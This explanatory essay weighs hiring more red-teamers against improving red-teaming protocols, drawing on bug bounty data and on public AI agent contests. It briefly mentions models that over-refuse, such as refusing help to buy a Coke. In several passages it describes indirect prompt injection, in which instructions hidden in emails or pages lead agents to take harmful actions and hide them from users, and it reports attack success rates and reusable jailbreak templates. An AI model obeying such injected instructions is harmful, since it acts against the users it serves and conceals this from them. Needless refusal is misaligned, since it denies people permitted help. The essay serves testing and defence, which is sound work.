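# Does recruiting more red-teamers beat designing better red-teaming protocols?

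## What red-teaming is and why the choice arises

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm, so that the people responsible for the system can study the failure and fix it. The term comes from the US military, which by the 1960s was using "red team" for the group that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and "blue team" for the one that represented the United States. People in computer security borrowed the term, and AI companies then borrowed it from them. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues recount this history in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) and find little agreement on what the term now covers.

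Red-teaming in AI usually targets a large language model, which is software that produces text piece by piece, or an agent, which is a language model connected to tools that let it read email, edit code or make purchases. Testers feed it inputs and look for outputs or actions that its developer has ruled out. A 2023 US presidential order defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". The definition does not specify how many people should do the testing or under what conditions, and an organiser with a fixed budget has to decide both. Money spent on more testers cannot be spent on better instructions, tools, access or rewards for the existing ones.

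### The parts of an exercise

OpenAI has brought in outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs a red-teaming campaign. The organiser first asks what could go wrong, who would suffer, and who or what would cause it. The answers determine which testers to look for. For the language model GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour. For DALL-E 3, it focused more on misleading images and bias.

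Next the organiser decides which version of the system the testers will see. An early version without safeguards shows the worst the model can do, though the findings may be out of date by the time the product ships. The finished product has all its safeguards, but ordinary users may already have it by then. Before testing starts, the organiser also writes instructions, provides an interface and tells the testers how to record what they find.

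Staff then judge whether each recorded output breaks an existing policy, and sometimes they discover that no policy covers it. In one case that went through the whole cycle, testers of the speech features in OpenAI's GPT-4o found that the model occasionally answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. OpenAI treated this as a fault, built safeguards against it, and wrote automated tests that detect when the voice drifts from the preset one. Turning a finding into a repeatable test matters a good deal for the budget, because human testing is expensive and, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge, its results become outdated as models change.

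### Headcount, protocol and what each costs

A recent contest illustrates both sides of the choice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material, such as an email or a web page, that an agent will read while doing a job for someone else. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

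Headcount, here 464, is the number of people, or separately run attackers, who test a system independently of each other. Protocol is everything the organiser decided about how those 464 would work. Gray Swan and its partners wrote 41 scenarios, of which 18 were for agents using business and household tools, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents operating a screen. They hid the models' names so that participants would not all concentrate on a favourite, gave feedback in real time and offered $40,000 in prizes. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a second automated judge scored the reply.

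Instructions are only one component of a protocol, but even they can vary a great deal. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and sorted the differences between their instructions into thirteen dimensions. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some organisers offered prize money, others a fixed payment, and others only the chance to contribute to AI safety.

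Headcount and protocol are not fully separate, because an organiser chooses who may enter as well as how many. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 exercise, held with the US standards institute NIST, that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. The organisers then picked testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, held in person at a security conference. The second group was smaller and more skilled, but it also had different targets and a different setting, so comparing the two exercises could not show which change mattered. It seems most sensible to count only the number of testers as headcount and to treat the entry rule as part of the protocol.

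The two options draw on the same budget lines in different ways:

| Budget line | More testers | A better protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Outreach, enrolment, vetting | Entry tests, if the organiser wants them |
| Pay and prizes | Wages for each extra person; nothing extra from a fixed prize pool | Larger rewards, or rewards for different things |
| Test environment | More model use | Building scenarios, tools and interfaces |
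| Instructions | Onboarding and answering questions | Drafting and trying out new versions |
| Judging | More reports to check | Building automated judges, hiring experts for appeals |

Prizes can make extra testers appear free. The $40,000 pool works out at about $86 per participant. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier and larger Gray Swan contest that offered $171,800 to almost 2,000 participants, also about $86 each. If another thousand people had joined either contest, the total prize money would have stayed the same and the average share would have shrunk, but the organiser would still have paid for the extra model use and judging.

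Judging submissions can become the biggest problem. Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its scheme for rewarding outside security reports into a public and a private one after a flood of AI-generated submissions. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, describes the same problem at Google, where poorly researched reports make real vulnerabilities harder to pick out. Triage, which means sorting reports into valid, invalid and duplicate, takes more work as the number of submissions rises, whether or not they are any good.

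Nobody outside the AI companies can work out how many additional testers they could hire for the cost of a given improvement in protocol. In a 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, most run by AI companies, and found complete costs for none of them.

The choice has become more pressing as the work has become harder. When Gray Swan opened its public testing platform in September 2024, the targets were chatbots, and clever participants could usually break even the best-defended ones within about a day. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company rebuilt the platform for agents in October 2026, with a $300,000 contest. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said setting up environments and attacks now takes much more technical skill, and fewer people are able and willing to do it. The platform's chat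 channel still has about 15,000 members, though Fredrikson said the community would be shrinking without the company's efforts to keep people engaged. This is one executive's impression, and channel membership is a poor count of capable testers. Still, if he is right, recruiting red-teamers and designing protocols are both getting harder. Microsoft is widening its pool of red-teamers. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents its External Red Team Alliance, which brings in universities, researchers and regional experts.

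### Bug bounties and the long record of software security

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. The company publishes what is in scope and what it will pay, outsiders look for flaws in their own time, and staff check the reports. AI companies run bounties too. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI raised its top payment to $172,000 in November 2026.

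Most of the long-run data on testers and rewards comes from software security, because bounty programmes have run for many years and every payment leaves a record of who found what, when, and for how much. Software flaws are also reasonably easy to count. Large public contests against AI models have existed for only a few years, and their targets change with every new release.

Microsoft's bug bounty programme provides a useful record of payouts and researcher numbers, but one could easily misread it. The company paid roughly $13 million a year between 2020 and 2023, according to SecurityWeek. Microsoft (2023) reported $13.8 million for that year, shared among more than 345 researchers. Two years later, Microsoft (2025) reported $17 million for 344 researchers. The following year, the total reached $20 million and the number of researchers rose to 562 (Abdullahi, 2026).

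Payouts first rose by about 23% with no change in the number of paid researchers, then rose by about 18% while that number grew by 63%. These figures can't isolate the effect of headcount, because Microsoft also changed its protocol. ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* attributes part of the latest increase to a policy called "In Scope By Default", which extended rewards to research that the programme had previously excluded. Long records are valuable, but headcount and protocol often change together in them. Microsoft's figures also leave out everyone who searched and found nothing, and they measure dollars paid rather than flaws found.

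### Where AI models differ from ordinary software

Evidence from software does not automatically carry over to AI, and two differences matter most. One is that a model's outputs vary from run to run. A language model usually chooses each piece of text partly at random from a set of likely candidates, so the same input can produce a refusal once and a forbidden answer the next time. If an input produces a forbidden answer in one of every 200 runs on average, a tester who tries it 100 times has about a 60% chance of never seeing one.

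A single failed attempt is therefore weak evidence of safety. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* tested 19 models with successful attacks from the 2025 contest. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of target behaviours with one query per behaviour, and the figure approached 100% for most models with ten. The queries drew on a bank of 4,700 different attacks, so the rise reflects differences between attacks as well as chance in the models' replies.

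The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the tester wanted. Because of randomness, it also depends on what the organiser counts as an attempt. In the contest described by Dziemian and colleagues, participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging. They made 271,588 tries and 67,634 submissions. The 8,648 successes give a rate of about 3% if every try counts as an attempt, and about 13% if only submissions count.

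The other difference is that a model's flaws can rarely be fixed cleanly. A programmer can often correct the faulty code and then check that the reported attack no longer works. A model's developer more often trains it on examples of the attack or adds a filter, and neither step guarantees that a reworded attack will fail. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times over* (Zorz, 2026) reports research in which training on more attacks even left agents easier to hijack. A model can also become too cautious, and Feffer and colleagues cite work on models that refused to help with buying a can of Coke. In the exercises they surveyed in 2024, it was often difficult to tell whether the developers had dealt with the reported risks.

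### Three aims of testing

Whether more testers beat a better protocol depends on the purpose of the testing. A company about to release a model may only need to know whether at least one serious failure exists. One convincing example is enough to stop the release, and further examples add little to that decision. The better approach is then the one that finds a serious failure sooner or more reliably. The 2025 contest could not have shown much difference between the two approaches by this measure, because participants broke all 22 models on every target behaviour.

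A team that intends to repair the model wants to find as many distinct flaws as possible. A raw count of successful attacks is misleading for this purpose because many of them may exploit the same weakness, and someone has to decide what counts as one flaw. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so the 8,648 successes must represent fewer than 8,648 flaws. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects to scoring exercises by count at all. It argues that the purpose is to improve the product and the organisation around it, and that an exercise should not try to "capture as many clever 'gotcha' flags as possible".

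A regulator or an insurer might ask instead how much risk remains. Estimating that requires a record of both failed and successful attempts by testers who resemble the expected attackers. Success rates in the same contest ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but participants chose their own targets, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. Because participants also knew more about each scenario than a real attacker normally would, Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, since more skilled participants could presumably have achieved higher rates.

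These aims can conflict. Paying only for the first report of each flaw encourages testers to spread out, which helps them find distinct flaws. But it also discourages them from reporting flaws that someone else has already found, and those repeat reports help estimate how much remains undiscovered. Readers therefore need to judge any result about headcount or protocol by the aim of the testing.

### The two positions

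Some people would spend the next part of the budget on recruiting. They think testers notice different things, so each additional independent tester might find something everyone else missed.

People who favour better protocols argue that instructions, tools, access and rewards largely determine what any tester can find, so extra testers under a poor protocol will mostly duplicate one another's findings. They would improve the protocol before recruiting anyone else.

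## The case for recruiting more testers

The argument for recruiting is that any one person can find only a limited number of flaws. Testers try what their particular skills and habits suggest and discover most of the flaws they can fairly early, so further hours from the same tester yield less and less. A newcomer with different habits can find flaws that the first tester might never have reached. An organiser who wants as many distinct flaws as possible should therefore keep adding people, and a moderately skilled tester who thinks differently may find more new flaws than the best tester would in another month.

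This argument took shape in software over about twenty years, from one programmer's observations about volunteers to a statistical study of bug bounties.

### Many eyes and different toolkits

In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) tried to explain why Linux, an operating system written by several thousand part-time volunteers, worked. Most developers at the time, including Raymond, believed that complex software had to be built by a small group working in isolation, with months of checking between releases. Linus Torvalds, who led the project, released new versions often, sometimes more than once a day, and let anyone read the code and report problems. Raymond summed up the lesson as "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

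Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that a bug can be deep for one person and shallow for another. He thought that each tester approaches a program with a slightly different "analytical toolkit", so adding testers raises the chance that someone has the right one for the hardest bug. He had first written that every problem would be transparent to somebody. Linus Torvalds objected that one person usually finds a problem and someone else understands it, and that finding it is the bigger challenge. His correction helps the case for recruiting red-teamers, who mostly have to find problems and can leave the repairs to the developer.

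Raymond also argued that debugging divides easily among many people, because they need to talk to a coordinator but hardly at all to one another. He saw little duplicated work in Linux and attributed this partly to rapid releases, which spread each fix before others could spend long on the same problem. The contributors had also selected themselves by using the software, learning how it worked and attempting a repair. Open code and daily releases are features of a protocol, so Linux's many contributors worked under unusually good conditions.

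Raymond's evidence was thin. He reasoned that a system as complex as Linux, changed by so many people, would have collapsed if he were wrong, but he had no version with far fewer volunteers to compare it with. The usual counterexample is Heartbleed, a severe bug in open-source encryption software that affected about 18% of HTTPS websites. Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow* treats it as a turning point for Raymond's law. Defenders of the law can reply that anyone could have read the code but few people did. That seems fair, but it makes the law hard to refute, since they can blame any surviving bug on too few people reading the code.

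### Why one tester runs dry

Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) gave a more exact version in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*. They wanted to explain why large programs become reliable so slowly, even with extensive testing.

Suppose each random test has a fixed chance E of triggering a particular bug. The probability that the bug survives t tests is then e^(−Et). After 1,000 tests, a bug that one test in 100 triggers will almost certainly have been found, but one that only one test in 100,000 triggers has a 99% chance of surviving. Large programs contain bugs at every rate in between, and once the easily triggered ones are gone, the rarely triggered ones cause most of the remaining failures. Brady and colleagues added up these survival curves and showed that the chance of a failure on the next test falls roughly as k/t, where k is a constant. This fits measurements from IBM's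 mainframe operating systems.

The number of bugs found then grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, so each doubling of the tests turns up about as many new bugs as the last. For example, a tester finds about as many between the 1,000th test and the 2,000th as between the 2,000th and the 4,000th.

So far the theory assumes that tests are spread at random over the whole program, but real testers concentrate on the uses they expect or the areas they know. Brady and colleagues showed that the constant k is proportional to the range of situations tested. If a team runs t tests on one tenth of a uniform program, that tenth ends up as reliable as if the team had run 10t random tests on the whole, while the other nine tenths keep all their bugs. The team's measurements will look excellent but give almost no information about how the program will behave for a customer who uses it differently.

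Brady, who ran a company selling risk software to investment banks, and two co-authors reported a pattern from their own experience. A debugging team improves a program quickly and then reaches diminishing returns. When somebody else takes over the "tested" software, several important bugs often turn up quite soon. Brady and his co-authors therefore advised having different testers work in parallel rather than one after another, since each would then find bugs more often. They gave no figures for these handovers, so this part of the argument depends on their own account.

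In theory, a new tester who covers untouched ground finds flaws quickly at first and then more slowly, while the existing tester has already slowed down. If the new tester has exactly the same habits as the existing one, recruiting them adds only as much as having the existing tester work twice as long.

However, the mathematics depends on which areas are tested, regardless of who tests them. An instruction that sent the existing tester into unfamiliar areas would work as well as recruiting another tester, provided the existing one could follow it. The case for recruiting therefore also assumes that testers can't easily change how they think. That is plausible, but Brady and colleagues did not test it.

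### What 35 bug bounties showed

In *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) examined this argument using dated reward records from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that runs bug bounties for other organisations. The records began with the platform's launch in December 2013. They did not cover private programmes or another 45 public programmes that did not disclose their rewards in detail.

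Their central finding is that the number of bugs found in a programme rose in proportion to h^1.10, where h is the number of researchers and the exponent has an uncertainty of 0.03. An exponent of 1 would mean that bugs rise in step with researchers, and a lower one would mean diminishing returns. With an exponent of 1.10, a programme with twice as many researchers has about 2.14 times as many bugs, or about 7% more per researcher. A programme with ten times as many researchers has about 12.6 times as many bugs.

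Maillart and colleagues compared this to bursts of activity in open-source projects, where each person who joins sets off a cascade of further contributions. Differences between individual testers could also explain some of it. A few people find far more than the rest, and a larger crowd is more likely to include one of them. The typical number of finds per person would then rise slightly with crowd size even if nobody influenced anyone else.

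Individual researchers soon ran out of finds in any one programme. The chance that a researcher earned more than x bounties from a single programme fell roughly as 1/x^1.63. If that held from the first bounty onwards, only about one researcher in 43 would earn more than ten. The curve also drops away at some maximum, which the preprint gives as 40 bounties in the text but 400 in a caption. The abstract of the journal version of *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow?* mentions only "a bounded number of bugs". The maximum seems likelier to be 40, because a limit at 400 would hardly show up unless the 35 programmes had paid tens of thousands of people. On the fitted curve, about one researcher in 400 would pass 40 bounties, and only one in 17,000 would pass 400.

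Maillart and colleagues fitted several other relationships of this kind. The table shows the effect of a doubling under each one. "Expected payoff" here is the chance that a researcher reaches a given number of finds, multiplied by the total reward for reaching it.

| What doubles | What changes | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in a programme | Bugs found | 2.14 |
| Time since the programme's launch | Bugs found per week | 0.76 |
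| Bugs found in a programme | Total rewards paid | 2.41 |
| One researcher's finds in a single programme | Expected payoff | 0.73 |
| One researcher's finds across all programmes | Expected payoff | 1.14 |

In a typical programme, the rate of bug discovery falls roughly as 1/t^0.4 after launch, so a year-old programme finds about a fifth as many bugs per week as it did in its first week. But Twitter's discoveries stayed almost constant, and those at the Russian social network VKontakte peaked months after launch.

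The last two rows show why researchers move around. Rewards rise as a researcher works longer on one programme, but the chance of another find falls faster, so a researcher does better by spreading the same effort over many programmes. Maillart and colleagues concluded that a programme should spend its resources on recruiting newcomers rather than on keeping people who have already done well. They criticised Uber for using its bounty programme to choose people to hire. In their view, Uber treated researchers as interchangeable, when each one finds things the others don't.

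They also recommended that programmes draw researchers' attention to major changes in the code and make reporting and payment easier. Both are improvements to the protocol, so even though their study has the best numbers in favour of recruitment, they did not advise spending on recruitment alone.

If twice as many researchers find 2.14 times as many bugs, and total rewards grow as the table shows, the bounty bill rises to about 2.6 times its old level, and each bug costs about 23% more. Later bugs may deserve the higher price because they are harder to find or more serious, but an organiser with a fixed budget can't simply double the number of researchers to get 7% more bugs per researcher.

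### Whether the exponent measures recruitment

The exponent of 1.10 comes from comparing different programmes rather than from adding researchers to one programme and measuring the change. A company with dozens of websites has more bugs than a start-up with one, and researchers go where they expect to find bugs. If they spread themselves in proportion to the bugs available, large programmes will have more researchers and more bugs, even if the last hundred researchers to join each programme found only bugs that the others would have found a week later.

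Maillart and colleagues' regressions show that programmes differ widely. Organisations with more popular websites received more reports per month, as did those that paid more per bug. When the researchers gave each programme its own baseline level of reports, to account for lasting traits such as reputation, the share of variation explained rose from 32% to 65%.

The study also presumably leaves out researchers who searched and found nothing, because its data are lists of rewards. A recruiter would have paid to attract those people too. Everyone counted therefore has at least one bug, which pushes the exponent towards 1 whatever the true effect of recruitment. On the other hand, bounty programmes generally pay only for the first report of a bug, so the totals should be fairly close to a count of distinct flaws.

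The best reply to these objections comes from following individual programmes over time. Maillart and colleagues looked at what happened to existing programmes when HackerOne launched new ones. Launches came at effectively random intervals averaging 57 days, so there is little reason to think they coincided with older programmes running out of bugs. After controlling for each programme's lasting traits, they found that each launch elsewhere was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month to a programme that had itself just opened. The target was as large and as weak as before, but researchers had turned their attention elsewhere and submitted fewer reports.

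This is the closest the study comes to an experiment, and it supports recruiting more testers. But it shows the effect of losing researchers' attention, which can happen without losing researchers if they spend fewer hours on a programme. The estimated effect also shrinks as programmes age, reaching zero at about 16 months. Maillart and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and the pattern is odd if older programmes most need new people.

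The objection about large and weak targets also doesn't apply to the decline in each person's finds, because that decline concerns one person in one programme. But a researcher may stop either because their skills have nothing more to reveal or because another programme pays better for the same effort. The mathematical model that Maillart and colleagues used does not distinguish between these explanations. The difference matters for the budget because a larger reward might bring back someone who left for better money, whereas someone who has run out of ideas needs replacing.

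This makes it reasonable to believe that extra researchers add findings to a given programme, but it is much weaker support for using 2.14 as a forecast. An organiser who doubles the headcount of an existing programme will probably get fewer than twice as many findings, and considerably fewer if the existing researchers already test most of what there is to test.

### Two thousand people against 22 models

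For AI systems, the best-documented case for recruiting many testers is the Agent Red Teaming challenge, which Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. In each scenario, the model played an agent with simulated tools, such as a medical clerk with access to patient records. Participants tried to make it leak confidential information, adopt a forbidden aim, produce prohibited content or take a prohibited action. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* notes that some successes satisfied the automated judges without meeting the scenario's purpose, so the true total is somewhat lower.

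Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* banned second accounts and automated tools, and it prohibited participants from sharing successful attacks until 30 days after it ended. The 2,000 participants therefore worked more or less independently, and the argument for recruiting more testers depends on that independence. Gray Swan also offered $100 to each of the first 50 newcomers to succeed, which is close to what Maillart and colleagues recommended.

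A much smaller group would have found a large part of this. Participants could score only once for each combination of model and scenario, and 22 models and 44 scenarios make 968 combinations. On the leaderboard that Gray Swan (2025) published, the top five people all finished with 924, and the company ranked them by speed. The tie suggests that 924 was the highest score possible. It equals all 44 scenarios on 21 models, or 42 scenarios on all 22, so each of the five had probably broken everything that was open to them. Any one of them working alone could have shown that nearly every model failed in nearly every scenario.

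The crowd succeeded an average of about 64 times per combination. A company deciding whether to release a model would need very few of those successes. Even the set of 4,700 attacks that the researchers kept for testing other models needed no more than five per combination. The top five testers together had 4,620 scored successes, nearly as many as that set contains, though with far less variety. They won about $33,000 in total, less than a fifth of the prize pool.

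However, Gray Swan learned who the five were by running the contest. An organiser trying to hire five people in February 2025 might have chosen others. A large open contest also helps find good testers, and that benefit carries over to the next exercise.

A smaller group would have been more likely to miss particular ideas. Some attacks in the challenge worked almost unchanged across many scenarios. One template got the agent to break its rules in 58% of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B, with only the requested task changed. A developer would badly want to know about such a template, and it may take only one person to think of it.

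The successor contest, whose first round in late 2025 drew 464 participants, suggests how rare these people are. Dziemian and colleagues identified five groups of near-identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. Four of the groups each came from a different single user, and the fifth came from nine users. If the organisers had admitted a random half of the participants, they would on average have lost two of the four single-user groups, and would have had a one in 16 chance of keeping all four. The group from nine users would almost certainly still have appeared.

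This is good evidence for recruiting more testers, but it is easy to overrate. Dziemian and colleagues grouped the attacks by similar wording, and people tend to reuse their own text, so someone else may have had the same idea and phrased it differently. When the researchers sorted the attacks by general strategy instead, only 27 categories covered the whole contest. A smaller crowd would probably have found most of the strategies but missed some of their most effective versions.

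Crowds also seem more useful when the target is hard to break. The toughest model in the late-2025 round, Claude Opus 4.5, failed in only 13 of 37 scenarios. About 12,000 attempts against it produced roughly 60 successes, an average of fewer than five for each scenario in which it failed. Half as many participants could easily have missed some of those 13 scenarios. The successes were also valuable because those included in the researchers' test set worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

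Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's attack success rate and the number of people who attacked it. This is weak evidence against recruiting, because most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, too narrow a range to reveal much. More attackers can also find more distinct flaws without raising the success rate.

AI companies have continued to pay for crowdsourced testing. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds of the successor contest between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a larger public bounty on the same kind of attack.

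One result of the 2025 challenge depended little on the number of participants. Gray Swan let them attack the agent by talking to it directly or by using indirect prompt injection. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect attacks 27.1%. The scenarios differed, so the type of attack may not explain the whole gap. But if Gray Swan had allowed only direct attacks, another 2,000 participants could not have found any indirect ones.

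## The case for designing better protocols

Advocates of better protocols think every red-teaming exercise has limits of this kind. Instructions guide where testers look, access determines what they can reach, and scoring determines which discoveries count. Extra testers working within the same limits will mostly repeat the existing testers' searches.

This argument holds even if testers have the varied toolkits that Raymond described, because they can still all go for the easiest target that earns a reward. The limits are also real. Feffer and colleagues' 2026 review of red-teaming instructions describes an exercise that capped each message at 30 words and a competition that gave no points to attacks that took too many turns of conversation. A weakness that appears only late in a long conversation would have earned no points in that competition, however many people had entered.

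Some of these limits are easy to change. An organiser can rewrite a page of instructions in an afternoon, and every tester benefits. Building new scenarios or tools takes much more work, so this argument applies mainly to instructions.

### Where testers go without direction

The six exercises in the 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues targeted Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and various models at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Organisers more often asked for "harmful" behaviour in general than for any particular failure, hoping that a broad request would produce a broad search.

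In one exercise, some testers with limited time kept returning to the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to get there. Crowdsourced testers generally worked in short sessions and could reach the model only through its public interface. They concentrated on areas where attacks came easily, and Feffer and colleagues warn that harder areas may have gone untested. Subject experts usually had more time, and some received versions of the model without its safeguards. They chose different risks and explored them in more detail.

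This is what the case for protocols predicts, but the experts differed from the crowd in skill as well as in time and access, so the survey can't show that a crowd given the same time and access would have searched as widely. It does show that a large group does not automatically spread out its search, and choosing the easy target is a sensible response to the rules when time is short.

Feffer and colleagues responded with a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. The questions cover which version of the model to test, what would count as success, what instructions and tools testers will have, and what blind spots the team might share. Nobody has yet shown that organisers who answer these questions find more flaws.

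### Tools or more eyes in software

Security researchers had reached a similar position about ordinary software almost a decade earlier. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes a system-dynamics model that the company built with researchers from MIT and Harvard and planned to present at a security conference in 2015. Such models simulate how quantities grow and shrink as parts of a system affect one another. The main quantity in this one was the stockpile of software vulnerabilities known to attackers but not to defenders.

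Defenders shrink attackers' stockpile of vulnerabilities by finding and fixing the same ones. The researchers compared ways to speed this up. Paying for more people to search helped, particularly with immature software that few outsiders had examined. But better tools and techniques for finding vulnerabilities shrank the stockpile more efficiently, and the researchers recommended that companies with mature software offer special rewards for them. "More eyes only get you so far", wrote Katie Moussouris, then HackerOne's chief policy officer. HackerOne also announced that the Internet Bug Bounty, a non-profit scheme it helped run, would start paying for tools.

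The conclusion is somewhat more credible because it went against HackerOne's business of supplying more people to look for bugs. However, the announcement gives no equations or effect sizes, so readers cannot tell how large the tools' advantage was or which assumptions produced it. BizTech Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Always the Best Solution for Software Vulnerabilities* said that bounties were not effective as a general approach beyond new releases, whereas HackerOne had said only that they were less efficient there.

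The model also measured success by whether defenders found what attackers had already found, while most red-teaming organisers want to find as many distinct flaws as they can. Moussouris acknowledged that many skilled people who sell vulnerabilities to governments say they find most of them without tools. If so, defenders with better tools might not find the same ones.

For AI, the distinction between mature and immature software may matter more than the headline finding. Companies replace their models every few months, so outsiders have had little time to examine each new one. In that respect, a new model resembles immature software, for which HackerOne thought bounties worked especially well.

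### Changing only the instructions

The most direct evidence on protocols comes from the 2026 study by Feffer and colleagues. Of the 228 exercises and methods they reviewed, 38 used human testers and 190 used automated attackers. Four of their thirteen dimensions concern the instructions: how specific the risk is, how long the text is, whether it includes examples, and whether it defines harm. The other nine are the testers' expertise, the system and route of attack, the rules of conduct, the tester's role, the evaluation method, the report format, time or query limits, whether people work simultaneously, and incentives.

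Organisers differed widely on all of these. One organiser told people to "make the AI behave badly", while others supplied taxonomies of harm with criteria for each category. Two teams testing the same system for the same kind of harm could receive almost entirely different instructions.

Feffer and colleagues then varied the instructions while keeping the attacker the same. They took five sets of instructions that organisers had written for human testers and had a language model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, to the body and to mental health) at three levels of specificity. The lowest level named only a broad category, such as physical harm. The middle level named a subcategory, such as loss of life, and the highest added a specific harmful request.

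This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks from each set, which an automated procedure then refined. Feffer and colleagues aimed the attacks at five models with publicly available weights, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Some responses failed for technical reasons, leaving 20,812 to analyze. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

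| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Examples included | 21.7% |
| No examples | 14.4% |
| Harm definitions included | 15.1% |
| No harm definitions | 18.7% |
| Low specificity | 18.3% |
| Medium specificity | 16.1% |
| High specificity | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |

The difference in success rate with and without examples is large enough to matter to a budget. A thousand attacks would produce about 217 successes with examples and 144 without, so an organiser who left out the examples would need about 1,500 attacks to get 217. If examples caused the difference, adding them would increase successes as much as making half again as many attempts.

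Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to imitate, while a formal definition may make a model more likely to refuse. They also suggest that short instructions let the attacker use what it already knows and long ones give it useful context, while medium-length ones restrict it without helping enough. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

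The effect of making instructions more specific depended on the type of harm. From the lowest level of specificity to the highest, the success rate fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for harm to autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level, then rose to 22.7% at the highest. This rise accounts for all of the partial recovery in the overall figures at high specificity. An organiser therefore can't assume that either narrower or broader instructions generally work better.

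### Five templates behind thousands of attacks

Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied the type of harm and the level of specificity, but every rewrite kept the examples and definitions from the original instructions. Thousands of attacks therefore provide only five independent cases for judging the effects of examples and definitions.

| Origin of instructions | Words | Examples | Harm definitions |
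|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 169 | Yes | No |
| Meta | 138 | No | Yes |
| KAIST, a South Korean university | 73 | No | No |
| Gray Swan | 159 | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | 373 | Yes | Yes |

The UK institute's instructions contain both examples and definitions, so they count towards both the 21.7% and the 15.1%. The only other instructions with examples are Anthropic's, and the only others with definitions are Meta's. If each template supplied a similar number of valid attacks, attacks from Anthropic's must have succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than those from Meta's. This difference could account for much of the apparent benefit of examples and the apparent harm of definitions.

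Anthropic's and Meta's instructions differ in other ways that could explain it. Meta's instructions told testers to avoid clearly offensive wording and limited their messages to 30 words. Some of the first attempts the model wrote from Meta's instructions were not attacks. One, for example, was a request for motivation from someone feeling down.

Other templates were a poor fit for the experiment. Gray Swan wrote its instructions for professionals probing computer systems, and a version rewritten to look for self-harm risks still included permission to restart machines. KAIST's instructions referred testers to a card of suggested strategies, but the rewritten version printed in the study has only a placeholder in place of the card. Neither template includes examples, so any trouble the attacker had with these templates would have made examples look more useful than they are.

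Length has a similar problem. Feffer and colleagues measured length after the model had rewritten the instructions, which originally ranged from 73 to 373 words. A difference between short and long instructions may therefore come from other differences between the organisations' instructions.

Feffer and colleagues also repeated the experiment with an unnamed proprietary frontier model and reported that the main findings held. But when the frontier model wrote the attacks, the effects of examples and definitions were no longer statistically clear in an analysis that adjusted for other differences between the five templates. They were clear without that adjustment, but the unadjusted analysis treats many attacks from one template as separate evidence about examples. When the frontier model was the target, length had no detectable effect, although it had been the strongest predictor for the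 other five models.

### How much the instructions mattered

Feffer and colleagues also compared the choice of instructions with the choice of target model. They used odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A typical difference between target models multiplied the odds by about 1.31, and a typical difference between types of harm multiplied them by about 1.24. For an attack with a 17% chance of success, the first factor raises that chance to about 21% and the second to about 20%. They therefore concluded that the type of harm mattered nearly as much as the choice of model.

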